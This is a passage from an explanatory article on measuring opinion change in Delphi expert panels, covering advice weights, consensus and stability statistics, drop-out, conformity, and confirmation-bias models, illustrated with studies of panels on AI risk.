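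Eva's weight is undefined because her first answer matched the advice, so the formula divides zero by zero. If the organisers had shown the panel's mean of 13.2% instead, her weight would have been 0, making her look like the most stubborn panellist.

The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose Eva's first estimate is 5% and the advice is 6%. If she moves to 7%, her weight is 2, and if she moves to 4%, it is −1. If she only answers in multiples of 5%, her smallest possible upward revision, to 10%, gives her a weight of 5. These weights are extreme mostly because the ratio divides by a gap of only one percentage point.

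Researchers handle such cases differently. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded the 2.33% of answers that were identical to the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* also truncated weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit, which affected 2.67% of observations. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed weights outside that range, while *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* kept weights between −1 and 2. However, the formula in this last paper uses absolute values, so it can't produce a negative weight. Taken literally, it would give the same score to someone who moved halfway towards the advice and someone who moved equally far away from it.

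These exclusions affect few answers in a typical advice experiment, but they could remove the most informative ones from an expert panel. The three panelists who all said 31% should have moved to 88% if their evidence was independent, but their weights would be undefined because their initial estimates were the same. The scientist who rightly went from 71% to 88% after hearing 86% would have a weight of 1.13, which many researchers would cut to 1. Weight on advice measures how far someone moves toward the advice, but a good reasoner may treat the advice as evidence and move past it.

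Even when every weight is well defined, the mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopted it and seven who ignored it.

How much people revise also depends on how far the advice is from their first answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on this. In the first, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, saw what they believed was another person's estimate, and answered again. When the advice was closest to their own answer, they kept that answer about 80% of the time. Across all the experiments, the average weight given to advice rose until the advice was about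 64% away from the first answer, then levelled off or declined slightly. The absolute revision generally kept growing, so distant advice had more influence than moderately distant advice by this measure, but slightly less when measured by weight.

### Regressing revisions on distance

Instead of calculating a separate ratio for each answer, researchers can fit a line through all the revisions:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × (panel mean − first answer) + error

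The slope, β₁, estimates how much further people move for each extra unit of distance from the panel mean. The intercept, β₀, is the predicted revision for someone who already agrees with the mean. The regression doesn't divide by an individual's distance, so Eva can stay in the analysis. For the five panelists, the slope is 0.28 and the intercept is −2.72 in percentage points. In log-odds, the slope is 0.33.

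Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, applied this method to an experiment in which groups of 12 people answered factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Participants answered each question five times and, in one condition, saw their group's mean after every round. The slopes for the six questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.97. The researchers concluded that revisions depend linearly on distance from the mean and that differences between individuals play little role.

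The question with a slope of 0.97 had an intercept of −176, so the slope may not mean that people almost completely adopted the group's view. Suppose eleven people answer 100 and one answers 1,300, so the mean is 200. The eleven ignore the mean and repeat 100, while the twelfth realises that 1,300 was far too high and switches to 100. The fitted line has a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of −100, although nobody moved to the mean and eleven people didn't move. The experiment's data contained a few large outliers, and Mavrodiev and colleagues acknowledge that these strongly affected the intercepts.

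Using a single slope is also questionable. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) measured distance on a logarithmic scale and found that people gave the group's estimate more weight the further it was from their own, up to a difference of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. This was mainly because they became less likely to keep their first answer.

*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends mixed-effects regression over ratios. This model can give each person their own slope and estimates the slopes together. It needs many answers from each panelist, which a panel asked only one question about extinction can't supply. A positive slope may also reflect regression to the mean, so it helps to have a comparison group that answers again without seeing feedback.

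### Consensus and stability

Consensus means that the panelists' answers are close to one another, while stability means that their answers have stopped changing. A panel can have either without the other. If everyone says 5% in one round and 20% in the next, the panel has consensus in both rounds but no stability. If half the panel says 1% and the other half says 50% in every round, the panel has stability without consensus.

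The panel in Autenrieth (2026), *How AI Systems Think About Education*, was stable but divided. In the second round, 23 experts rated the importance of 48 principles for AI systems used in teaching, on a scale from 1 to 9. Only 29 principles reached consensus, defined as an interquartile range of no more than 1 and a rating of 8 or 9 from at least 70% of the experts. Between the second and third rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same, but the experts remained split on questions such as whether AI should offer students emotional support.

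In one respect, that figure probably overstates how settled the experts' views were, because a nine-point scale doesn't register small changes of mind. The last round is also not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it covered only six disputed items, which Autenrieth had reworded and illustrated with examples, and only 17 experts took part, six fewer than before. Two of the six items reached consensus. On one of them, about diversity as a resource, the interquartile range fell from 1.5 to 0. Given the new wording and smaller panel, this could have happened without many experts being persuaded.

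Group statistics can also remain constant while individuals change. If one panelist moves from 1% to 50% and another moves from 50% to 1%, the mean, median and spread stay the same. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared each panelist's answers with their own answers from the previous round. It used weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when the answers are identical. Twelve students ranked eight statements about teamwork by importance over three rounds. One statement had a median rank of 4 in every round, but its kappa fell from 0.70 between the first two rounds to 0.52 between the last two, which means that individual students' rankings of it became less consistent.

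Conversely, drop-out can make opinions appear to change when they haven't. The share of students who agreed with another statement went from 58% to 70% and back to 59%, but seven students agreed in every round. Two students who disagreed in the last round had skipped the second.

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among five software engineers who ranked eight pieces of code by difficulty in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then 0.93 over three rounds. The number of pairs whose order the engineers disagreed on fell from 13 to 4, out of 28. The rankings clearly converged, but these figures don't show whether all five engineers changed their rankings or one outlier moved closer to the rest.

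Some studies measure stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rivero Gutiérrez and Samino García (2020), in *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels*, argue that even when experts reach consensus, organisers should check whether this coefficient has changed before ending a Delphi study. But their own results show that the coefficient can change little when experts move apart. On whether eyewear manufacturers and wholesalers should work more closely with retailers, the interquartile range doubled from 1 to 2 on a four-point scale, while the coefficient rose only from 0.26 to 0.29.

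The coefficient is especially unsuitable for probabilities. If three panelists put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2% and 3%, the coefficient is 50%. If the organisers ask for the chance of survival instead, the same panelists answer 99%, 98% and 97%, and the coefficient is about 1%. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* uses a threshold of 25% as part of its definition of "stable consensus". The survival answers would meet that threshold, but the extinction answers would not. A coefficient from a single round also can't show stability, although the protocol compares rounds separately.

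Other studies rely on significance tests. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* treats answers as stable if a McNemar test finds no significant difference between rounds. This test compares the number of people who switch from yes to no with the number who switch from no to yes. If ten people switch each way, it finds no difference, even though 20 people have changed their minds.

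*Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the changes. But four revisions are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if Cara, Dev, Finn and Gus had all moved in the same direction, the p-value could not have been lower than 12.5%. A small panel can therefore pass this test of stability however much its members change their answers.

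### Ranges and confidence

Eva said 5% in both rounds, so every measure based on her answers gives her a revision of zero. But if she was guessing in the first round and then found that other people had reached similar estimates from different evidence, she might now be much more confident in 5%.

For quantities, organisers can detect this by asking for a range. In the probabilistic Delphi method that Wilson and colleagues describe, experts give five numbers in each round: a median, a value on either side of it, and the lowest and highest plausible values. Suppose an expert estimates that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost a country $10 billion next year, with a plausible range of $2 billion to $50 billion. After the feedback, the expert still says $10 billion but narrows the range to $6 billion to $18 billion. The expert now considers a $40 billion loss implausible, which could matter a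 great deal to an insurer.

An expert's range can also widen if they learn that colleagues have considered scenarios the expert had overlooked. The expert may keep the same best guess but become less certain of it. An organiser who recorded only best guesses could not distinguish this expert from the one who became more confident.

Change is harder to measure for one-off events, because panelists give only a single probability. Organisers can separately ask how confident panelists are in their answers, as Schultze and colleagues did on a seven-point scale. Their participants' confidence rose most when the advice was close to their first answer, although they were then least likely to change that answer. Looking only at revisions would have suggested that they had ignored the advice.

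But greater confidence isn't proof of learning either. In the first experiment, a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each participant's own first answer by a set percentage, so the advice contained no new information about the distances between the cities. Participants believed it came from someone who had ranked highly on the same task.

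## When answers change for reasons other than learning

Panelists may change or keep their answers between rounds for reasons unrelated to what they learned from each other. Several of these reasons could apply to the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026.

The study's 272 experts answered in September, October and November 2025. They considered 24 risks, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They also rated, on five-point scales, who was vulnerable and who was responsible for addressing the risk. As feedback, the researchers showed them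 histograms of the panel's ratings, anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of the comments.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. The paper's text doesn't report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so it doesn't show whether the experts converged, but other researchers could check using the public data.

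The experts also seem to have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings, including their estimates of catastrophe, in response to the panel. The main text describes feedback before both later rounds, but the supplement's examples show severity feedback only in round 3, while vulnerability feedback appears in rounds 2 and 3.

### Regression to the mean

Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error that differs each time a person answers. Someone who gives an unusually high first answer probably had an upward error, so their next answer will tend to be lower even if they see no feedback. This is called regression to the mean.

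Suppose half of a panel has a settled view of 20% and the other half 40%. Each time they respond, chance moves each person's answer 10 points up or down. In the first round, a quarter of the panel says 10%, half says 30% and a quarter says 50%.

The organisers then ask again without showing anyone anything. Everyone who said 10% has a settled view of 20%, so half of them now say 10% and half say 30%. Their average rises from 10% to 20%, while the average of those who said 50% falls to 40%, which halves the gap between the two groups. A regression of revisions on distance from the panel's mean would have a slope of 0.5, as if people had moved halfway towards that mean.

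But the panel as a whole hasn't converged. Some of the people who first said 30% now say 10% or 50%, so a quarter of the panel still says 10%, half says 30% and a quarter says 50%. Regression to the mean doesn't reduce the spread of a whole panel unless the random errors get smaller.

Regression to the mean can mislead organisers who select people or questions based on the first answers. If they use those answers to divide the panel into two camps, the camps will tend to move closer together in the next round. If they repeat only the questions that divided the panel most, the answers will tend to be less divided the second time. This may have helped two of the six disputed principles reach consensus in the last round of Autenrieth's study of AI in teaching.

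If the slope is 0.5 in a comparison group that saw no feedback and 0.6 in the group that did, the feedback accounts for only 0.1. The comparison also controls for people who changed their minds just because they had more time to think. If the panel is split into two camps, organisers can assign people to them using an earlier survey or their published views, so that errors in the first answers don't determine who is in which camp.

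### Drop-out

In the MIT and Queensland study, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, and 58 did not. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, a panel can converge without anyone changing their mind. Dissenters may leave because they see little point in defending a view again after seeing in a histogram that hardly anyone shares it.

The five-person panel from the previous section shows how much one departure can change the results. Suppose Gus, who said 40%, leaves after the first round and the other four repeat their answers. The mean falls from 13.2% to 6.5%, and the standard deviation falls by 46%, from 17.0 points to 9.2. When all five stayed and four of them revised their answers, the standard deviation fell by only 28%.

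Organisers can check whether dropout changed the results by recalculating the first-round results using only the people who also answered in the last round. They should also compare the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those who stayed. The 272-expert study would need a separate check for each risk, since the number of experts rating a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163. If the experts who rated environmental harm left at the same rate as everyone else, only about 27 of them finished.

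Feedback can also affect who leaves the panel. Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave one group of experts summary statistics and rationales and another only rationales, then compared drop-out, opinion change and agreement between the groups. Without the drop-out figures, organisers might prefer the feedback that produced more agreement, even if it did so only by driving more dissenters away.

### Conformity to the majority

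In experiments published in 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with others who, on his instructions, gave an obviously wrong answer about something everyone could plainly see. Delphi panelists don't face the majority in person, but they usually still see what the majority thinks.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that two kinds of pressure towards consensus remain: normative pressure, which comes from wanting to fit in, and informational pressure, which comes from thinking the majority is probably right. They also warn that panelists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

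It can be reasonable for panellists to move towards the majority's view because they treat it as evidence, unless the majority are all relying on the same evidence. An organiser can vary the number of people who hold a view separately from the number of reasons given for it, to get some idea of which one panellists are responding to.

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) did this with simulated panels. They first collected answers and reasons from 30 people on ten short-term forecasting questions, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Another 252 people, recruited online, then answered yes or no to each question, gave a reason and stated their confidence. Each of them saw 6 to 18 of the first group's answers and could revise their own.

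The researchers showed every participant twice as many answers that disagreed with their own as agreed with it. For some participants, everyone on the same side gave a version of the same reason. For others, each side gave three different reasons, which the researchers repeated in the larger panels. A participant who saw 18 answers saw more opposing answers than one who saw 9, but no wider range of arguments.

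The method also requires far fewer participants. The researchers calculated that comparing real groups of 5 and 9 with adequate statistical power would take 840 people. Simulated groups would require 120, plus perhaps 60 to supply the answers.

Conformity was weak. Even in the condition with the most revision, participants changed just over one answer in ten. They changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7 (counting the participant), but more often as the groups grew to 19. The variety of reasons had no significant effect on its own. Bolger and colleagues suggest that people weighed the arguments in small groups, had too much to read in larger ones, and followed the majority in the largest. They didn't test this explanation, and the differences were small.

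The majority view also depends on whom the organisers recruit. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, warns that pooled feedback hides differences between groups. Patients, for example, are more likely than health professionals to call an outcome essential. In the AI study, only 9 experts said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities. An expert from one of these companies who looked at a histogram therefore saw mostly the opinions of people who worked elsewhere.

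*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) directly tested whether the feedback panelists see influences their ratings. The researchers randomly assigned panelists to see ratings from only their own group or from several groups, then compared their later ratings. If panelists in such a trial move towards whichever ratings they are shown, the choice of feedback is affecting the result.

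Experts who revise their answers are not always conforming. One expert in the AI study raised several ratings of vulnerability to overreliance on AI because the rest of the panel had rated it low, which the expert thought was a mistake.

### Clarified questions

Panelists sometimes disagree only because they understood a question differently. Removing such "artificial disagreement" is one purpose of Delphi, according to the AI study, and the experts' comments suggest there was a lot of it. One expert asked whether "harm" meant all the harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. Another asked how to classify a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

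Suppose two experts expect scams involving AI to cost $150 billion over five years, and think $145 billion of this would be lost even without AI. One counts the full $150 billion and chooses "catastrophic". The other counts only the $5 billion that AI adds and chooses "severe". If the organisers explain which number they want, the experts will agree, although neither has learned anything about scams.

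Clarifying a question's wording is still worthwhile because it makes the final answers easier to interpret, but answers that change as a result aren't evidence that the experts persuaded each other. To separate the effect of clarification from that of feedback, organisers can give half the panel only the clarified wording and the other half both. They can also ask people who revise their answers whether they now think differently about the risk or about the question.

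Discussing wording sometimes reveals a disagreement that clearer wording won't remove. One expert continued to rate regulators as "minimally responsible" for addressing AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who aren't responsible for the crimes they try. Most of the panel gave governance actors a high responsibility rating for most risks. The researchers had defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so experts could agree on the facts and still weigh these three differently.

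### Fatigue

On average, the experts in the AI study said they had relevant knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks. For each risk, they were asked to rate seven kinds of actor twice, once for vulnerability and once for responsibility, and to rate 14 industries. An expert who answered everything about eight risks would have given 224 ratings and 16 probability distributions for severity before reading the comments and completing two more rounds.

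A tired panelist can save effort by copying the panel's median, which looks like convergence, or by repeating an earlier answer, which looks like stability. Bolger and colleagues note that people with too much information to process often fall back on simple rules or give up on careful reasoning. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues studied how panel size and diversity of opinion affect this burden, and asked participants how enjoyable and interesting they found the task.

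Fatigue is easier to detect if each panelist gets the questions in a random order. If panelists then copy the median more often on the questions they see last, the cause is probably tiredness, since the late questions are the same on average as the early ones. Response times and the length of written reasons can give further clues.

### Pre-filled answers, public positions and coarse scales

Many Delphi studies remind panelists of their earlier answers because, as *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains, weeks may have passed since the last round. The AI study went further and filled in the experts' earlier answers to reduce their burden. An expert who did nothing in a later round would therefore have given the same answers again.

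Pre-filling shows panelists their old answers, which makes them less likely to give different ones by chance. This reduces regression to the mean and makes a recorded change more likely to be deliberate. But an unchanged answer becomes much harder to interpret, because the panelist may have thought hard about the feedback or skipped the question. To distinguish between these, organisers could leave the boxes blank for a random half of the panel, or make everyone confirm each answer they want to keep.

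Some experts did reconsider before keeping their ratings. One read the other comments on unreliable AI systems and still considered the companies that deploy them "extremely vulnerable", because a bank's fraud detection could fail if its supplier's model did. But the researchers chose which comments to publish, partly for being clear and concrete, so the published ones don't show how many experts did this.

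Public commitment can also keep answers from changing, because a panelist who has defended an estimate in front of colleagues may not want to abandon it. Delphi's anonymity reduces this pressure, but experts often arrive with positions that are already public. About 85% of the experts in the AI study had made at least three substantive contributions to research or policy on AI risk. One of them left a set of ratings on the welfare of AI systems unchanged and mentioned having published on the subject. That expert may have known more than the others or found it harder to change position.

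An organiser could test whether publicly committing to a first answer discourages panelists from revising it by randomly choosing whose first answers to circulate with a name attached. If the named panelists revise less than the anonymous ones after reading the same feedback, commitment is probably the reason.

Coarse scales hide some changes of opinion. In the forecasting experiment, a participant who went from 90% confident in "yes" to 55% was counted as not changing their answer, because the main measure recorded only switches between yes and no. The AI study's severity question was much more sensitive, because experts could move a few percentage points from one severity level to another. The study's five-point scales for vulnerability and responsibility were less sensitive than that question.

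The rule for consensus on those scales was also fairly loose. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, but the figure in the supplement is 50%. Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable a group is, and 5 choose 2, 20 choose 3, 55 choose 4 and 20 choose 5. Their ratings range from "minimally" to "extremely" vulnerable, but they would count as consensus under the supplement's rule, though not under the main text's.

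The rule may also have affected one of the study's findings, that experts agreed most about extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). If the median is 5, more than half the experts must have chosen 5, because there is nothing above it. These items therefore always meet the supplement's 50% condition, while an item with a median of 3 may not. The 90% condition is easier to meet when the median is 3, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count, whereas only 4 and 5 count when the median is 5. Researchers would need the individual ratings to work out the overall effect.

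### Who moves after feedback

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, take the final average as the group's judgment. For feedback to improve that average, it isn't enough for everyone to move towards the middle.

Suppose three panelists estimate how many of 100 companies suffered a certain kind of cyberattack last year, and the true number is 10. They say 10, 20 and 60, so their mean is 30. If they all move halfway to the mean, their estimates become 20, 25 and 45. These are closer together, but the mean is still 30, and the panelist who was right is now wrong. If that panelist stays at 10 while the others move to 15 and 35, the mean falls to 20, which is closer to the true number because the less accurate panelists moved more.

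Panelists don't know who is most accurate, so something else has to lead the less accurate ones to revise. One theory is that less accurate people tend to be less confident and therefore more willing to revise. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, found some support for the link between confidence and revision. Among people forecasting Australian rules football, those who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their forecasts.

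In the 2023 experiment, participants' initial confidence, which averaged about 77%, did not predict whether they would change an answer. People who scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, did change more often, but their changes didn't make them significantly more accurate. Neither did the size of the group or the variety of reasons.

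Overall, about as many answers got worse as got better, but the less accurate participants may well have been more willing to move. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right to begin with, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct. If 65 out of 100 answers were right at first and five changed in each direction, people would have changed 14% of the wrong answers but only 8% of the right ones. The design also made improvement difficult, because everyone who started with the right answer saw a majority arguing for the wrong one.

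The participants in this experiment were not chosen for their expertise and couldn't compromise between yes and no, so the results don't show that expert panels rarely change their minds. Bolger and colleagues point out that panelists in real Delphi surveys usually change their answers much more. Some of that extra change may be learning, but some may occur because real surveys last for weeks, lose panelists and sometimes reword questions.

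It isn't clear whether reasons work better than numbers. Bolger and Wright argue for giving panelists detailed reasons. In a 2005 experiment that Bolger and colleagues cite, people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, especially written ones. But on one question in the 2023 experiment, many more participants switched to the wrong answer than to the right one after reading the arguments.

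That experiment can't settle the matter, because every participant saw reasons and no comparison group saw only numbers. Its authors say that laboratory evidence doesn't yet support any particular type of feedback. Forecasts are also a noisy test, since a well-argued forecast can turn out wrong. The football study therefore compared participants' forecasts with those of expert pundits rather than with match results. This reduces the role of luck but assumes that the pundits' judgement is sound.

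### When a panel is right not to move

An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a panelist learned nothing. The panelist may have read all the feedback carefully and found that they already knew the reasons in it.

In the AI study, a comment about cyberattacks and another about AI systems pursuing their own goals both relied on research into the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. The first cited METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Experts who had already accounted for METR's results had no reason to change their estimates after reading either comment, like the three panelists at 31% who had all read the same study.

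Those experts would still have learned something about each other. An expert who had assumed that the others reached similar estimates from different evidence would now know that many of them relied on the same research. Their agreement would be less reassuring, so this expert might reasonably keep the same estimate but feel less confident in it.

Organisers can look for this by asking panelists which reasons in the feedback were new to them, and whether those reasons bear on the question. Panelists won't remember perfectly what they already knew, but their answers would help. If hardly any of the reasons were new, the panel had little cause to change its estimates. If panelists say several reasons were new and important but keep exactly the same estimates, they may be giving the evidence too little weight.

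## Discounting evidence and filtering it through a hypothesis

Some panelists discount evidence, giving it less than its full weight by the same factor whichever hypothesis it favours, so they are slow to respond to evidence of any kind. Others filter evidence through the hypothesis they already hold, which affects how much weight they give it or how they interpret it. They resist only evidence that goes against that hypothesis.

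A panelist who discounts evidence will still reach the right answer given enough of it, but one who filters it through a hypothesis may grow increasingly certain of the wrong answer however much arrives.

### Weights on the log-odds scale

A single weight, w, can describe both habits:

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × ln(likelihood ratio)

The weight w is always 1 for a full Bayesian and a fixed number between 0 and 1 for someone who discounts. A weight of 0.5, for example, turns a likelihood ratio of 4 into 2 and a ratio of 1/4 into 1/2.

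For someone who filters, w depends on which hypothesis they currently favour. It might be 1 for evidence that supports the hypothesis and 0.5 for evidence against it. It can be negative if the panelist reads a finding against their hypothesis as support for it. For example, someone who expects an AI catastrophe might hear that a model failed a hacking test and conclude that it was hiding its abilities.

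The economist Daniel Benjamin, in a 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, uses a model with two parameters:

odds after = (likelihood ratio)^c × (odds before)^d

The exponent c is the weight on the evidence, and d is the weight on the prior. If both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If c is below 1 and d is 1, the person discounts the evidence. If d is below 1, the person neglects the base rate. In experiments, both tend to be below 1.

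The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to how someone treats evidence. Suppose a panelist starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If c and d are both 0.5, the new odds are 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, which is 40%. A full Bayesian would have reached only 31%. The panelist seems to have overreacted, despite giving the evidence half its weight, because they also gave their prior half its weight.

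Neither exponent depends on which hypothesis the person favours. Representing filtering would require one value of c for evidence that supports that hypothesis and another for evidence against it.

Discounting may be a response to the cost of changing one's mind. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, point out that changing a belief takes mental effort and can damage a scientist's or politician's status. In their framework, a person weighs how well a new belief explains the evidence against how far it is from the old one. Doubling the penalty for distance has the same effect as halving the weight of all evidence. Beliefs can also bring rewards, such as acceptance by colleagues, that make a person more likely to choose them. Their simulations broadly reproduce confirmation bias and polarization, which shows that such costs could produce these patterns,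 but not that they do in real people.

### Two findings that cancel out

Three panelists give a 10% chance that a new AI model can break into a company's network. They learn that it passed one hacking test, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and then that it failed another, with a ratio of 1/4.

| Panelist | At first | After the pass | After the fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 10% | 31% | 10% |
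| Discounter who halves all evidence | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Sceptic who halves only unwelcome evidence | 10% | 18% | 5% |

The sceptic doubts that the model has the ability, so the pass is unwelcome and only doubles the sceptic's odds, from 1:9 to 2:9. The fail is welcome and counts in full, which cuts the odds to 1:18. The discounter halves the weight of both findings and ends up back at 1:9.

After the first finding, the discounter and the sceptic are both at 18%, so nobody could tell them apart. This is a problem for panels whose feedback mostly points in one direction, because the difference appears only when a finding supports the sceptic's view. The gap can also become very large. Five pairs of opposing findings would leave the discounter at 10% but take the sceptic to about 0.3%.

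Even a panelist's responses to findings in both directions don't prove that they are discounting the evidence. Someone who honestly thinks the tests are poor, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2, would also go from 10% to 18% and back. To distinguish discounting from an honest judgment that the tests are poor, an organiser has to know how strong the panelist thinks the evidence is, ideally by asking before the results come in.

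People can respond lopsidedly to evidence without filtering it through a hypothesis. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, studies people who ignore weak evidence, whichever side it favours. This often makes sense for someone with limited attention, but it creates a bias towards theories with rare, striking confirmations and frequent, weak disconfirmations. Compte's example is the belief among maternity nurses that a full moon brings more births. They remember a hectic night under a full moon but dismiss other hectic nights as bad days.

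Some theories about AI risk may have the same structure. Suppose a serious incident has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a hypothesis, while each month without an incident has a ratio of 0.93. Twenty quiet months would nearly cancel the incident, so a panelist who started at 10% should end up at about 9%. A panelist who ignores each quiet month as too weak to count would rise to 31% after the incident and stay there. This panelist would make the same mistake whichever hypothesis they favoured at the start.

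### Evidence read as its opposite

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) contains the best-known model of filtering. In the model, one of two hypotheses is true, and a person starts by giving each a 50% probability. They receive independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. When a signal conflicts with the hypothesis they currently favour, there is a probability q that they misread it as supporting that hypothesis. They read signals that support it correctly, don't realise they misread any, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

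With the pass rates from the hacking example, θ is 0.8. Suppose q is 0.5 and the person favours the wrong hypothesis. Only 20% of the signals they receive support that hypothesis, but they misread half of the other 80% as support too. They therefore count 60% of all signals in its favour, and on average each new signal makes them more confident in it.

This happens whenever (1 − θ) + qθ is more than one half, which means:

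q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

Suppose each signal has an 80% chance of being correct (θ = 0.8), and let q be the chance that a person misreads a signal against their current hypothesis as supporting it. The person will eventually abandon a wrong hypothesis if q is below 37.5%, but may never do so if q is higher, even after infinitely many signals. If q is 50%, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives a chance of about 9% that the person ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis.

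Weaker evidence makes permanent error much more likely. If θ is 0.6, so that each signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 17%. With q still at 0.5, the chance of permanent error rises to 34%. In another of Rabin and Schrag's examples, a person starts out 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis, misreads a third of the signals that contradict their belief, and receives signals with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. That person has nearly an 80% chance of never changing their mind.

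Much of the evidence that panels on AI risk discuss is probably weak in this sense, so even mild filtering could cause lasting errors. But Rabin and Schrag doubt that people pay any attention to very weak signals. They also keep the misreading rate q fixed for simplicity, although people may well misread more as they become more confident. If all you know about someone who filters this way is which hypothesis they favour, that hypothesis is still more likely than not to be true.

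### When the order matters

Someone who discounts evidence gives every finding the same fixed weight, so the order of the findings makes no difference. Order can matter to someone who filters evidence through a hypothesis, if it changes which hypothesis they favour along the way.

Suppose two panelists start at 50% and give half weight to evidence against the hypothesis they currently favour and full weight to all other evidence. One hears about the passed test first and moves to 80%. The failed test now counts against the hypothesis this panelist favours, so they drop only to 67%. The other hears about the failed test first, drops to 20%, and then rises only to 33%. Both have the same evidence, and a Bayesian would be back at 50% in either order. The sceptic who started at 10% would end up at 5% in either order, because neither finding would have taken them past 50%.

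Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning and Confirmation Bias* that first impressions and confirmation bias have a substantial economic impact in the market for financial advice. An organiser who shows every panelist the same rationales in the same order could give them all the same first impression. Randomising the order for each panelist would at least keep their errors from all being in the same direction.

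A panelist's history can also show which way their current estimate is likely to be wrong. In Rabin and Schrag's model, suppose each signal is correct 80% of the time (θ = 0.8) and people misread half of the signals that contradict their current belief (q = 0.5). Two people who have each counted three signals for a hypothesis and two against will both put its probability at 80%. But if one of them saw the three favourable signals first, that person may have misread the second and third. Someone who knew about the bias and the order would put the probability at only 36%.

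The second person saw the two unfavourable signals first and began to favour the hypothesis only after the last signal. While they still doubted it, they may have misread a favourable signal as unfavourable. The same observer would put the probability at 91%. So a panelist who has recently switched views may not be confident enough, while one who has held the same view all along is probably too confident.

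### When camps move apart

Filtering can push two camps further apart even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the sceptics on a panel start at 10% and the worried camp at 90%. Both see the passed test and the failed test, but each gives half weight to the result that contradicts its view. The sceptics drop to 5% and the worried camp rises to 95%. If both camps had discounted all the evidence equally, neither would have moved.

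One-sided evidence is harder to interpret. If both camps see only the passed test, the sceptics rise to 18% and the worried camp to 97%. The gap narrows slightly in percentage points, from 80 to 79, but grows in log-odds. If both camps had followed Bayes' rule, the gap in log-odds would have stayed the same.

Rabin and Schrag review several experiments in which people who saw the same evidence ended up disagreeing more. In the most famous one, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. The participants read one study that found that the death penalty deters crime and another that found that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. Afterwards, the supporters reported believing more strongly in deterrence, and the opponents less strongly.

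In a 1991 experiment, Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same accounts of an accident at a power plant and a false military alert. Afterwards, 54% of the supporters were more favourable and 7% less, while 45% of the opponents were more hostile and 7% less. An AI incident that someone stops in time could easily divide a panel in the same way, with one camp impressed that the safeguards worked and the other alarmed that they were needed.

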